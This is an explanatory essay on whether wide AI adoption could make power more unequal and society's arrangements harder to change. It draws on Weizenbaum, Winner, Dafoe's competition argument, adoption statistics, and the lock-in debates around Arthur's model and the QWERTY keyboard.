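# How widespread AI use could entrench unequal power and narrow society's choices

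## The argument, its terms and its origins

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques that let computers find patterns in data, generate text and images, and pursue goals within set limits. Companies, governments and private people use it for work that clerks, analysts, officials and programmers used to do unaided. Much of the worry about AI concerns systems that fail, or that someone misuses. Another worry applies even to systems that work well. Writers in philosophy of technology, economics, political science and AI research have argued that wide use of such systems could make power more unequal and leave societies with fewer workable ways to organise themselves. Their arguments fit together into five premises and a conclusion:

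1. AI is hard to refuse once rivals use it.
2. AI is hard to give up once it is in wide use.
3. Its use shifts power toward some groups.
4. Its use makes some social arrangements unworkable or harder to reach.
5. Those who gain can protect their gains.

Conclusion: as AI comes into wide use, power becomes more unequal, and the arrangements under which people live become harder to change.

This is a reconstruction, since none of the writers named below sets out all five premises in this order. Two of the most important were writing about older technologies, Joseph Weizenbaum about mainframes in 1976 and Langdon Winner about reactors and bridges in 1980.

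The conclusion combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that power becomes more unequal, which follows mainly from the shift of power toward some groups and their ability to protect what they have gained. The second is that arrangements become harder to change, which follows mainly from the difficulty of giving AI up and from the alternatives that its use rules out. A reader could accept all of one claim and very little of the other. For example, AI might make a handful of companies enormously powerful while leaving juries, trade unions and elections as workable as before.

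All five premises are also matters of degree, so showing that an effect exists does little to support the argument without evidence of its size. For example, some law firms will refuse to use AI if refusing slightly reduces their profit margin, but almost none will if it means losing their clients.

### The vocabulary

A *social arrangement* is a way of organising work, government, law or ownership that a society could adopt, such as jury trial, wage labour or universal suffrage. A society's *feasible range* is the set of arrangements it could adopt and sustain without unbearable losses, given its technology and its rivals. Its *flexibility* is how cheaply and quickly it can move between arrangements in that range. A country might manage well with public hospitals, private hospitals or a mixture, but need twenty years and a great deal of money to switch. Its feasible range is wide, but its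 flexibility is low. A small trading state with powerful neighbours might have only two workable tax systems but be able to switch between them in a single budget, which gives it a narrow range and high flexibility.

*Entrenchment* is the process by which an arrangement, or a distribution of power, becomes harder to change. It often begins with *path dependence*, in which present options depend on the order of past events, including small and accidental ones. A common cause is *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that a technology becomes more worthwhile to each user as more people use it. *Lock-in* is extreme entrenchment, in which the alternatives are out of reach in practice. It need not be permanent, since a new invention or a lost war may end an arrangement that nobody could change for fifteen years.

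*Power asymmetry* is a lasting difference between groups in what they can do, or can make others do. The definition covers two ideas that philosophers usually separate, which Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, calls "power to" and "power over". Power to is close to ability, while power over is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do, whether by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. Lazar measures power over by its degree (how much Alice can do to Bob), its scope (how much of his life she can affect) and its concentration (how many people she has power over). Concentration can matter more than degree. Someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, but may still decide an evenly split election.

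AI can increase people's power to do things while also giving others more power over them. Lazar points out that language models might give professional expertise to people who cannot now afford it. A tenant with a chatbot, for example, can send a good legal letter, but the company that runs the chatbot gains some influence over what millions of tenants read about their rights. Evidence that AI helps poor or unskilled users is therefore good news about what they can do, but it doesn't show who has power over whom.

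Two more terms concern people inside institutions. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need, such as labour, taxes or military service. *Discretion* is an official's or worker's freedom to interpret a rule or depart from it in a particular case, as when a benefits officer accepts a form that arrived a day late.

### Unequal power and lost flexibility

A society can be equal and still be stuck with its rules. In a hypothetical fishing cooperative of two hundred households, each household has one vote and one equally good stretch of water, and the founding charter requires unanimous consent to change a rule. No household can order another about, but any household can block a change.

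In a hypothetical city-state, the ruler controls the courts, the treasury and the militia, and nobody else controls anything. Every three or four years a new ruler takes over, rewrites the tax code and redistributes the land. Power in this city-state is about as unequal as it could be, but its rules keep changing.

Either condition can occur without the other because power asymmetry is a comparison between groups, while flexibility is how easily a society can move from one set of rules to another. A society can spread power so evenly that no one can push a change through, or concentrate it so heavily that one person can quickly change the law. In the city-state, taxes and land law are flexible, but rule by whoever holds the palace is permanent. It therefore matters which arrangements can change and who can change them. If new AI companies kept overtaking old ones, that would show that the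 leaders' positions were insecure, but not that anyone outside the industry had gained a say.

Each condition can also cause the other. Rigid rules can produce unequal power, as they would if the fish in the cooperative's waters moved north and the northern households grew rich by luck. A society able to redraw its boundaries would share out the gains within a season. Under the charter, however, a single northern household can veto the new map every year, and before long the southerners are crewing northern boats for wages. In the city-state, the unequal power comes first. If one ruler finds a way to stay, for instance by using the treasury to pay the militia double, the tax code then changes only when it suits him. The fifth premise, that those who gain can protect their gains, describes this second route.

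### Weizenbaum and the computer that kept things as they were

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that the computer had helped preserve existing American institutions. After the Second World War, these institutions were straining under growth and complexity. He thought the strain could have prompted political innovation, but the computer relieved it. Stalder's *Computers as conservative technologies* (1999) reproduces the central passage, in which Weizenbaum writes that the computer arrived in time to save structures that "might have been either radically renovated or allowed to totter".

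In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the engineer Jay Forrester had told the US Navy in a memorandum that people in an organisation could not pass messages fast enough for modern air warfare. Weizenbaum thought the armed forces could have stopped making decisions of that kind, or reorganised so that smaller units, closer to events, made them. Instead, they used computers to keep information gathering, planning and command at the centre.

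Weizenbaum drew another example from his own work helping to design an early computer system for the Bank of America. In an interview, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he recalled that banks at the time were serving a fast-growing population and expected many more cheques. Without computers, he said, they might have had to decentralise, or to regionalise in some way. He called this a social invention, which the computer made unnecessary.

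Weizenbaum was describing entrenchment rather than a narrower feasible range. Computers made a large, centrally run bank workable at a scale where it might otherwise have broken down, which removed the reason to try anything else, though decentralised banking remained possible. Any narrowing came later. He wrote that modern society had not needed computers to survive, but that enthusiastic adoption soon made them necessary, at least to the form of society they had helped to shape. This is an early statement of the premise that a technology in wide use is hard to give up. He also noticed that firms adopted computers even without pressure from rivals. Managers planning for a computer often studied their own operations closely, found improvements that required no computer, and bought the machine anyway for reasons such as fashion or prestige.

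The banking case is inconclusive because nobody knows what the banks would have done with all those cheques. Weizenbaum claimed only that they might have decentralised. They might also have hired more clerks or raised their charges. He extended the claim to Japan and Germany in a single sentence.

### Winner's two kinds of political technology

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) described two ways a technology can settle a political matter. In the first, the makers could have built it differently, and their early choices favour some people over others for as long as it stands. In the second, the technology requires a particular political order, or at least suits it far better than any other, whoever designs it. Winner argued that early design choices matter so much because they become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, so the original flexibility vanishes for practical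 purposes after the first commitments.

His famous example of a design choice is the roughly two hundred unusually low overpasses on Long Island. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, specified the low height to discourage buses on his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then have trouble reaching the beaches.

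Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found very little evidence for Winner's story. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro relied on two conversations held long after the event, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured a bridge at eleven feet with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion. Park authorities across the United States already barred buses and lorries from parkways, with apparently one exception, the road to George Washington's house at Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. People could also reach the beaches by railway or by Long Island's dense network of ordinary roads.

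Joerges concludes that the power people see in built things comes from authorisation rather than shape. By authorisation he means the rules about who may use a thing, and the standing of those who make and enforce the rules. Some details in his article fit this conclusion well. Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, the main resort in the story, and in 1951 he reported to the mayor that the 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away. A veto and a fare can exclude people regardless of how anything is built. In a reply to two critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges said that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his article, which calls the story counterfactual.

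Part of Winner's point holds whatever Moses intended. The state could lift the ban on buses in a day, but the bridges would still be too low until someone paid to rebuild them. The bridges make a cheap change expensive, which is enough for entrenchment. Winner did not think intention essential either. He wrote that the most important cases fit neither "intended" nor "unintended", because the technology already favoured certain social interests long beforehand.

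Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend Winner's analysis from the bridges to social media algorithms. Joerges's emphasis on authorisation seems to suit software better than it suits bridges, because users cannot rewrite an algorithm but the company that runs it can do so in a day.

Nuclear power is Winner's example of a technology that requires a political order. Reactors and their fuel are dangerous, so guarding them takes surveillance and policing, and a central authority to direct both. A society that chooses reactors also takes on this security system and its central authority, and finds the decision very difficult to reverse. University Affairs' *Adopting AI is a social contract*, an opinion piece about higher education, applies the example to AI. It argues that adopting AI, like passing a law, binds a society to certain futures and rules out others.

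Joerges notes that Winner graded such technologies by whether they strictly require a social order or are merely compatible with it, and by whether the requirement is internal to the way the technology works. Reactors score high on both counts because the danger is in the fuel, whoever owns the plant. The comparison with AI holds only if something in AI itself also requires central control, and it is not obvious that anything does. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and its developer can keep it private. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it themselves. If open-weight models are good enough for most purposes, central control of AI is a choice that companies and governments make. AI would then resemble Winner's case of early design choices, and how many of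 the commitments people had already made would matter a great deal.

### Inequality and the long-term future

Critics of AI had meanwhile based their case about unequal power on systems already in use. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, argued that people at the margins of society are harmed most when algorithmic systems fail, while those who create the systems, mostly large technology companies and elite universities, benefit most. Her evidence came from audits of image datasets and a study of influential research papers. It concerns who gains and who loses, and has little bearing on whether the result can last. One of her findings suggests that it may not, since Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures, was no longer available for use after her audit, although a research dataset is far easier to give up than a system on which a hospital or a tax office depends.

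Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, looked at the same inequality over a much longer span, focusing on effects that future generations would still feel about a hundred years after the decision to build or deploy a system. They describe a feedback loop in which companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more of the market, and can then gather still more of all three. Rich countries may pull away from poor ones in a similar way. If the powerful keep getting the benefits while the powerless lack access and bear more of the harm, the cycle becomes harder to break than it is today, and inequality could persist for a very long time.

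Gaining power and keeping it are separate parts of the argument. A group could gain power suddenly, by controlling much stronger AI than anyone else, or slowly, as automation pushes labour's share of income towards zero and leaves the owners of capital in control of the future. Later writers discuss a broader version of the slow route as gradual disempowerment. To keep its power, the group could use AI to identify and suppress opponents. It could also build its aims into systems that run much of society, and these systems, unlike human successors, might pursue the same aims reliably for a very long time.

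Clarke and Whittlestone present these as possibilities, not forecasts. They think AI will probably shift the balance of power, but say it is unclear whether the shift will be towards more equality or less. Faster growth, for example, could reduce poverty. They had particular difficulty finding literature on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. This may be because such effects are rare, or because people who are worried about AI write more papers about its effects than people who aren't.

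Their survey also gives a historical reason to expect that societies will adopt AI whether or not they like its effects. They suggest that competitive pressure has so far shaped history more than deliberate choice has. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, and states that industrialised left the others behind. Their third example is Japan, which they say largely eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, then took them up again in the nineteenth century to repel the threat of Western colonisation. This example is doubtful. Joerges mentions it in a footnote as another story too good to check, citing a review by the historian Conrad Totman, who found that Japan had neither meant to give up firearms nor done so. The argument rests mostly on farming and industrialisation, which this doubt does not affect.

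## How competition makes adoption hard to refuse

People choose their tools and laws, but competition may still shape history more than those choices do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, explained how in a 2015 defence of a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Most scholars who used the phrase meant it as a criticism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence through the ordinary spread of AI, summarises his argument that economic and military competition constrains what happens at a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while.

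Groups choose technologies and institutions for many reasons, such as religion, habit or a sense of fairness, and some of these choices happen to make them richer or better armed than their neighbours. The stronger groups then conquer the weaker ones, take their trade, or frighten them into copying. Eventually, most surviving groups have competitive technologies and institutions, even if nobody chose them for that reason.

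Small groups can still choose freely which technologies to adopt. Amish communities in the United States decide district by district which machines to allow, and most refuse to own cars or take electricity from the grid. These are real choices, reached through sermons, quarrels and compromises, but the Amish can live this way partly because the US military protects them. By contrast, the great powers of the last 150 years all adopted railways, steel and electricity.

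Competition of this kind narrows a society's choices more the weaker a society would become by refusing a technology, and the readier its rivals are to take advantage. Several political arrangements may still remain feasible. For example, both monarchies and republics ran railways.

### How a useful technology can leave people worse off

Competition between states may do harm because what makes a state strong may not make its people's lives better. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argued this in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), where "anarchy" means the absence of any government above the states. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, they claim that a seemingly beneficial technology can lower well-being by making unequal forms of state more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for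 people".

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that in a state where citizens share power, each has a welfare of 10, and the state has a military strength of 100. In a state run by a small elite, each subject has a welfare of 6, and the state has a strength of 90. A new technology adds 1 to welfare in both. It also adds 5 to the strength of the first state and 30 to the strength of the elite state, perhaps because the elite can now collect taxes without anyone's cooperation. The elite state is now stronger, by 120 to 105. If it conquers the first state, or the first state copies its form of government, people who started with a welfare of 10 end up with 7. Yet the technology raised welfare under each form of government, so a citizen asked whether to allow it would have had good reason to say yes.

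The result depends on which form of state gains more strength. If we swap the 5 and the 30, the same competition spreads the more equal form. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a review of mathematical and historical models, describes a theory in which the form of state depends on the main military technology of the day. Weapons that favour "looters", such as horses, tend to produce monarchies, while other weapons favour "producers". Most early states were monarchies, but a few were republican or mixed. So competition alone is no reason to expect inequality. We also need reason to think that AI favours unequal states, and that depends largely on whether rulers will still need people's work.

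### Japan and the gun

Japan is the standard example of a society that escaped this pressure and later faced it again. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades warlords were fielding large numbers of gunners. A lord who refused guns on principle would have had to fight lords who used them.

The Tokugawa family won the war, took the title of shogun in 1603 and destroyed its last serious rivals at Osaka in 1615. After a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had about two centuries with almost no fighting. The shogunate licensed gunmakers and restricted their output, and Japanese guns changed little while European ones improved greatly. In 1853 Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan then rearmed quickly, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in a war.

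Totman's work rules out the popular version of this story, in which the samurai renounced the gun. But the argument about competition requires only that Japan could let its weapons fall behind while it had no dangerous rivals, and had to catch up when they appeared. Totman's objection doesn't contradict this, although a single case with a well-known ending is weak evidence for a general law.

Japan's freedom from military competition came with a very unequal distribution of power. The country could neglect its guns because one family had defeated all its rivals. The shogunate kept the peace by making lords spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, and it tightly restricted foreign trade and travel.

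When the competition returned, Japan changed its social order as well as its weapons. The new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned most samurai from wearing swords in 1876. Its leaders made some of these changes for domestic reasons, but the choice of weapons also played a part, because an army of conscripts with modern rifles had little need for a hereditary warrior class.

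AI would be harder to restrict than guns were under the shoguns, who could license a limited number of gunsmiths and leave farming and trade alone. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists four features that could set AI apart from earlier automation: it automates cognitive tasks, it scales globally, it is a general-purpose technology, and it matters to national security. Because the same technology has military and commercial uses, a government that restricts it for one purpose risks falling behind in the other.

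### Two centuries of technology adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for the effect of rivalry on the adoption of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in roughly 160 to 170 countries from 1820 to 2008. They focused on adoption rather than invention because most countries import nearly all their technology. Established industries usually lose from a new technology and lobby their government to block it, so Milner and Solstad wanted to explain why governments ever let it in.

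The answer they propose is fear of other states. In their mathematical model, a government chooses how much support, *s*, to give a new technology. Firms offer it money or votes to block the technology, and consumers offer it the same to allow it. All of them also want the country to come out well from any dispute with a rival. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

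Here V is the expected payoff from disputes with other states, which rises with *s*. The other two terms are the technology's value to firms, which falls with *s*, and its value to consumers, which rises with *s*. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers each care about it. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the chance of a dispute divided by the spread of strength among possible opponents. In the model, a state that is clearly weaker backs down, so only well-matched states fight. When states are close in strength, such matches are common and a little more technology is more likely to change the outcome. A rise in τ therefore makes the government want the technology more and gives firms less reason to pay to keep it out.

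To test this, Milner and Solstad measured how evenly power was spread among states in each year. They took each state's average share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They squared the shares, added them up, adjusted for the number of states and took the square root. The score would be 0 if all states were equal and 1 if one state had everything. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

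Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in the annual growth of technology use per head from 4.26% to 5.6%. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign power, the effect grew by about 20%, as we would expect if fear of rivals was speeding adoption.

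Sweden's railways show how military competition can press a parliament to adopt a technology it has long resisted. For more than twenty-five years, Sweden's parliament had refused to fund railways, and two attempts to build them with private money had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The military use of railways had been common knowledge for years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. The parliament that met the next month soon agreed to large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

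Milner and Solstad's statistical result is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption but very little evidence that refusal is impossible, which limits what it can show about AI. Concentration explained between about 20% and 50% of the yearly variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, depending on how they measured it. But all the factors in their main model together explained only about 9% of the variation between particular countries, technologies and years. Steel and energy use are also partly measures of technology, though the result held when they dropped both from the index. A more basic problem is that they chose the twenty technologies because many countries had come to use them widely, so any technology that states successfully refused would be missing from the sample.

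Milner and Solstad expect competition to be weaker when a few states hold most of the power, partly because the others see less point in trying to catch up. An AI race dominated by the United States and China, as it is commonly pictured, might therefore put less pressure on the rest of the world than one among eight or nine equals.

### Firms and states using AI

Firms face a harsher version of the mechanism than states do, because they go out of business far more often. Take a hypothetical translation agency that charges 12 cents a word. A rival starts editing machine translations and charges 7. The agency can refuse to do the same as long as its clients will pay the extra 5 cents, and some will, such as literary publishers or courts that require a sworn translator. If the rest leave, the owner must adopt the software or close. If she and everyone else in the trade adopt it, prices settle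 near 7 cents and the clients keep most of the saving. Her profit is then no higher than before, but she can't go back to charging 12 cents.

A race like this can make the people in it worse off. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models people who invest in education to keep up with technology and with one another, and compares them to AI companies racing to improve their chatbots. In the model, half the population ends up with wages too low to cover what they spent on education. Technological progress can lower welfare if people dislike risk enough. The threshold is a relative risk aversion of 1, at which a person would be indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their income. Above it, at some levels of technology, people would do better to stop growing than to continue. Many economists' estimates lie above 1, but the result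 comes from a model economy and shows only that such a trap is possible.

Managers who see the danger of adopting AI may still find it hard to refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an argument that where regulation is weak, companies can be legally obliged to harm human welfare if that serves their shareholders. This probably overstates the law, which generally gives directors wide discretion. But shareholders can replace directors who give up profit to avoid doing harm.

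Much of the pressure on states to adopt AI comes from the expectation of falling behind. In *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, Wang (2025) uses theories of state formation to argue that competition for sovereign AI, roughly AI that a state controls itself, is changing what states can do. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a widespread feeling in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that the contest is becoming zero-sum. It adds that no competitor has a clear idea of what winning would look like or what its investments will bring.

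Adoption driven by fear differs from the process Dafoe described, in which groups suffer for choices that really do weaken them. A government that buys AI systems out of fear may gain strength or waste money, and if it wastes money, competition should eventually put it at a disadvantage. Until then, fear can still make refusal very difficult. Critics of technological determinism have long objected that treating a technology as unavoidable is antidemocratic, and Dotson (2015) extends their work by asking how people come to think this way. Their objection is a good one when the threat is imaginary, but a change of beliefs will not protect a country from a rival that really is getting stronger.

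### What the adoption figures show

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, about 18% reported using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, in answer to the same question. Nearly four in five firms were still operating without reporting any AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found faster change among large companies. Of those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

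These figures are strong evidence against the claim that refusing AI is already ruinous for a typical American firm. If it were, firms that refuse AI would be closing or adopting it much faster. But the average may hide trades in which refusing is already expensive. The survey also counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank, and most firms are very small.

Slow adoption of AI now is a poor guide to how hard it will be to refuse later. Electric motors supplied only about half of American factories' mechanical power by around 1920, almost forty years after the first commercial power stations opened, but hardly any factory could do without electricity afterwards. This comparison has the same weakness as the list of twenty technologies, because both leave out the many products that reached a fifth of firms and then stopped, which historians rarely write about.

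The flat profit figure could mean that AI isn't much use to most companies, in which case they can refuse it safely. It could also mean that they are in the same position as the translation agency, where everyone has to adopt and the customers keep the gains. High adoption wouldn't show that competition forces companies to use AI, since Weizenbaum saw managers buy computers for fashion and prestige. Neither of these surveys measures whether firms that refuse AI lose customers to otherwise similar firms that use it, which is the evidence needed to settle the question.

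### How strong is selection among states?

Dafoe's mechanism is based on the logic of natural selection, which works on large populations in which many individuals die without offspring. There are only about two hundred states, and they rarely cease to exist. Costa Rica has survived without an army since abolishing it after a civil war in 1948, and Iceland has no standing army either. If states can survive without armies, it is hard to see why competition should force them to adopt AI.

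Part of the answer is that somebody else often pays for the protection. Iceland, as a NATO member, is in a position like that of the Amish, on a larger scale. A state can also change its form without ceasing to exist, because it copies a successful neighbour or its lenders insist. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising power in Europe. They standardised things like weights and measures, and this economic order went along with a greater capacity to wage war.

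The spread of the sovereign state beyond Europe gives Dafoe's argument less support. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, writes that the sovereign state displaced its rivals in Europe and was "then transplanted globally". Many countries are sovereign territorial states because an empire drew their borders or because new governments adopted an existing model, so their similarity does not show that each tried the alternatives and found them weaker.

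Scholars also disagree about how rivalry between states affects their internal organisation. In one model described in *Why we live in hierarchies*, more intense warfare produces larger and more complex political units. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition produces larger but decentralised empires where states are thinly spread, and larger, more centralised states where they are densely packed. Competition speeds up centralisation only if rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule, which come mainly from economic development and better transport and communications that make direct rule cheaper. Even without foreign competition, rulers try to extract as much as they can because they have rivals at home. If this is right, a lasting peace between the great powers would do less to stop AI from centralising government than Dafoe's mechanism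 suggests.

Rich, competitive countries have also made different choices about the same technology in many cases. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France kept dozens of reactors running. American farmers grow genetically modified crops on a vast scale, while most European farmers grow none. Dafoe's defenders can reply that these countries could refuse because they had substitutes. A factory runs equally well on electricity from coal, gas or wind, although it may pay more.

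Whether AI has substitutes depends on the use. A court can keep using human judges, but an air force may have no other way to track hundreds of drones at once. Even the two leading rivals use AI differently in government. Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* contrasts China, whose digital government is very effective, with the United States, which lacks a clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy. It attributes part of the difference to federalism and to Americans' views on what government should be allowed to do. Competition may not have had time to remove this difference, or it may never be strong enough to.

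Rivals can also agree to hold back. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) gives the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as an example of a structure between anarchy and a single central power, designed to prevent both war among the states and despotism at home. That arrangement lasted over seventy years but ended in civil war.

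Parties to such agreements may cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. AI developers can hold back for a while on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their training in 2026, but for a limit to last, rivals would need to see that everyone was keeping to it. This is easier when there are few rivals. Milner and Solstad make the same point about nuclear technology, where two superpowers could collude in a way that a larger number of equals could not. Limits would therefore be easier to agree on if there were only three or four leading AI developers, but people outside those companies and governments would have little say in them.

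## Why a technology in wide use is hard to give up

A firm that adopted a technology because its rivals did may want to drop it later, once the pressure has eased or the drawbacks are clear. By then, its customers may be sending files in the new format, and the staff who knew the old method may have retired. These obstacles grow with the number of users, so a technology can be hard to give up simply because many people use it.

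### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of this. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. People choose one after another, and each keeps what they chose. Their payoff is a personal preference plus a return that grows with the number of people who chose the same technology before them:

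payoff from A = a + r × n_A

payoff from B = b + r × n_B

Here a and b are how much the person likes each technology for its own sake, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of each, and r is how much each earlier adopter adds to a technology's appeal. r might be positive because manufacturers improve a product as they gain experience with it, or because users need their products to be compatible.

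Suppose Bob prefers B by 5 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 units to its value for him. He chooses A if 0.5 × (n_A − n_B) is greater than 5, that is, if A leads by more than 10 adopters. Now suppose half the population is like Bob and the other half prefers A by 5 units. While neither technology leads by more than 10, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one depending on who happens to come next. Once A's lead reaches 11, Bob's half of the population also chooses A, so nobody chooses B again.

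Each technology has an even chance of winning, and on average one wins after 121 adoptions. Who chooses first can therefore make a big difference. If the first five people all prefer A, perhaps because they went to the same trade fair, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 73%. If the same five people arrive after B has won, they choose B. A small subsidy also works only if it comes early. When A leads by 12, people like Bob gain just 1 unit by choosing A over B, so a subsidy of 2 for B would change their minds, but when A leads by 50 they gain 20, and the same subsidy would have no effect.

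*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. People then turn to the less-used technology, so both survive and early accidents average out. Both can also survive if the returns to adoption grow at first but then level off. The returns to using AI may well level off, since the ten-millionth user of a chatbot probably adds very little for the next one. Returns within an office or a profession, where people have to work with each other's documents, may matter more.

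### How often does lock-in do harm?

In the example above, one half of the population gets its favourite and the other half doesn't, and the reverse outcome would have been no better overall. Arthur gave a second example in which everyone has the same payoffs and the market picks the worse technology:

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
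| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it gives 10 and B gives 4. That choice makes A even more attractive to the second person, who also chooses it, and so on. After 90 adoptions, people are getting 19 from A when they could have been getting 31 if everyone had chosen B.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis objected that someone who knew these numbers could make money by preventing this. A company that owned B could pay each of the first ten users a little over 6 units to choose it, and each of the next ten a little over 3. B would then be as attractive as A without further payments, and the company could recover its money from later users. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices often persist. Some of these choices are harmless, such as the direction in which clock hands turn, and others are mistakes that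 nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and reached it at a worthwhile cost, which they think is rare.

Much of the argument has been about typewriters. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought this had left the world with a much worse keyboard than the one August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert's survey of the dispute, *Path Dependence*, reports that the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage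 at 2 to 6% at most, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that retraining typists would cost more than it was worth, but notes that they never addressed David's point about the typing schools.

Laboratory tests also haven't settled whether people get stuck with a worse technology. The economists Hossain and Morgan had people choose between competing platforms, one of them clearly worse. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), players never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty contests, even when it had a head start. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, got the same result, but it disappeared after a seemingly innocent change, which was to raise the payoffs to players who failed to coordinate. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in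 because they ignored status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what they have.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't switched to a better keyboard if one existed. David considered this argument circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure, then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no failure. The most profitable choice for one company can also differ from the best choice for everyone together. David asked why the sceptics shouldn't have to show that the losses are small, instead of leaving others to show that they are large.

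Britain's coal wagons support David's argument better than the keyboard does. Railways there were still using tiny, badly braked wagons in the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The problem was widely known, and the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the wagons in 1915. But collieries and other firms owned many of them, the law entitled these owners to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the fleet. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

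The disagreement is mostly about whether lock-in wastes money, a narrower question than whether it makes change difficult. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that a society should keep an inferior arrangement if switching costs more than it gains. But people are still stuck with that arrangement, and it may harm some of them while benefiting others. The sceptics' evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that markets often pick bad technologies, but a much weaker reason to think that societies can easily abandon the technologies they have.

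### Collingridge's dilemma

Liebowitz and Margolis set honest mistakes aside because nobody could have avoided them, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, saw these mistakes as the main problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem would be dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time people learned about smog and traffic jams, they had already built suburbs where people needed a car.

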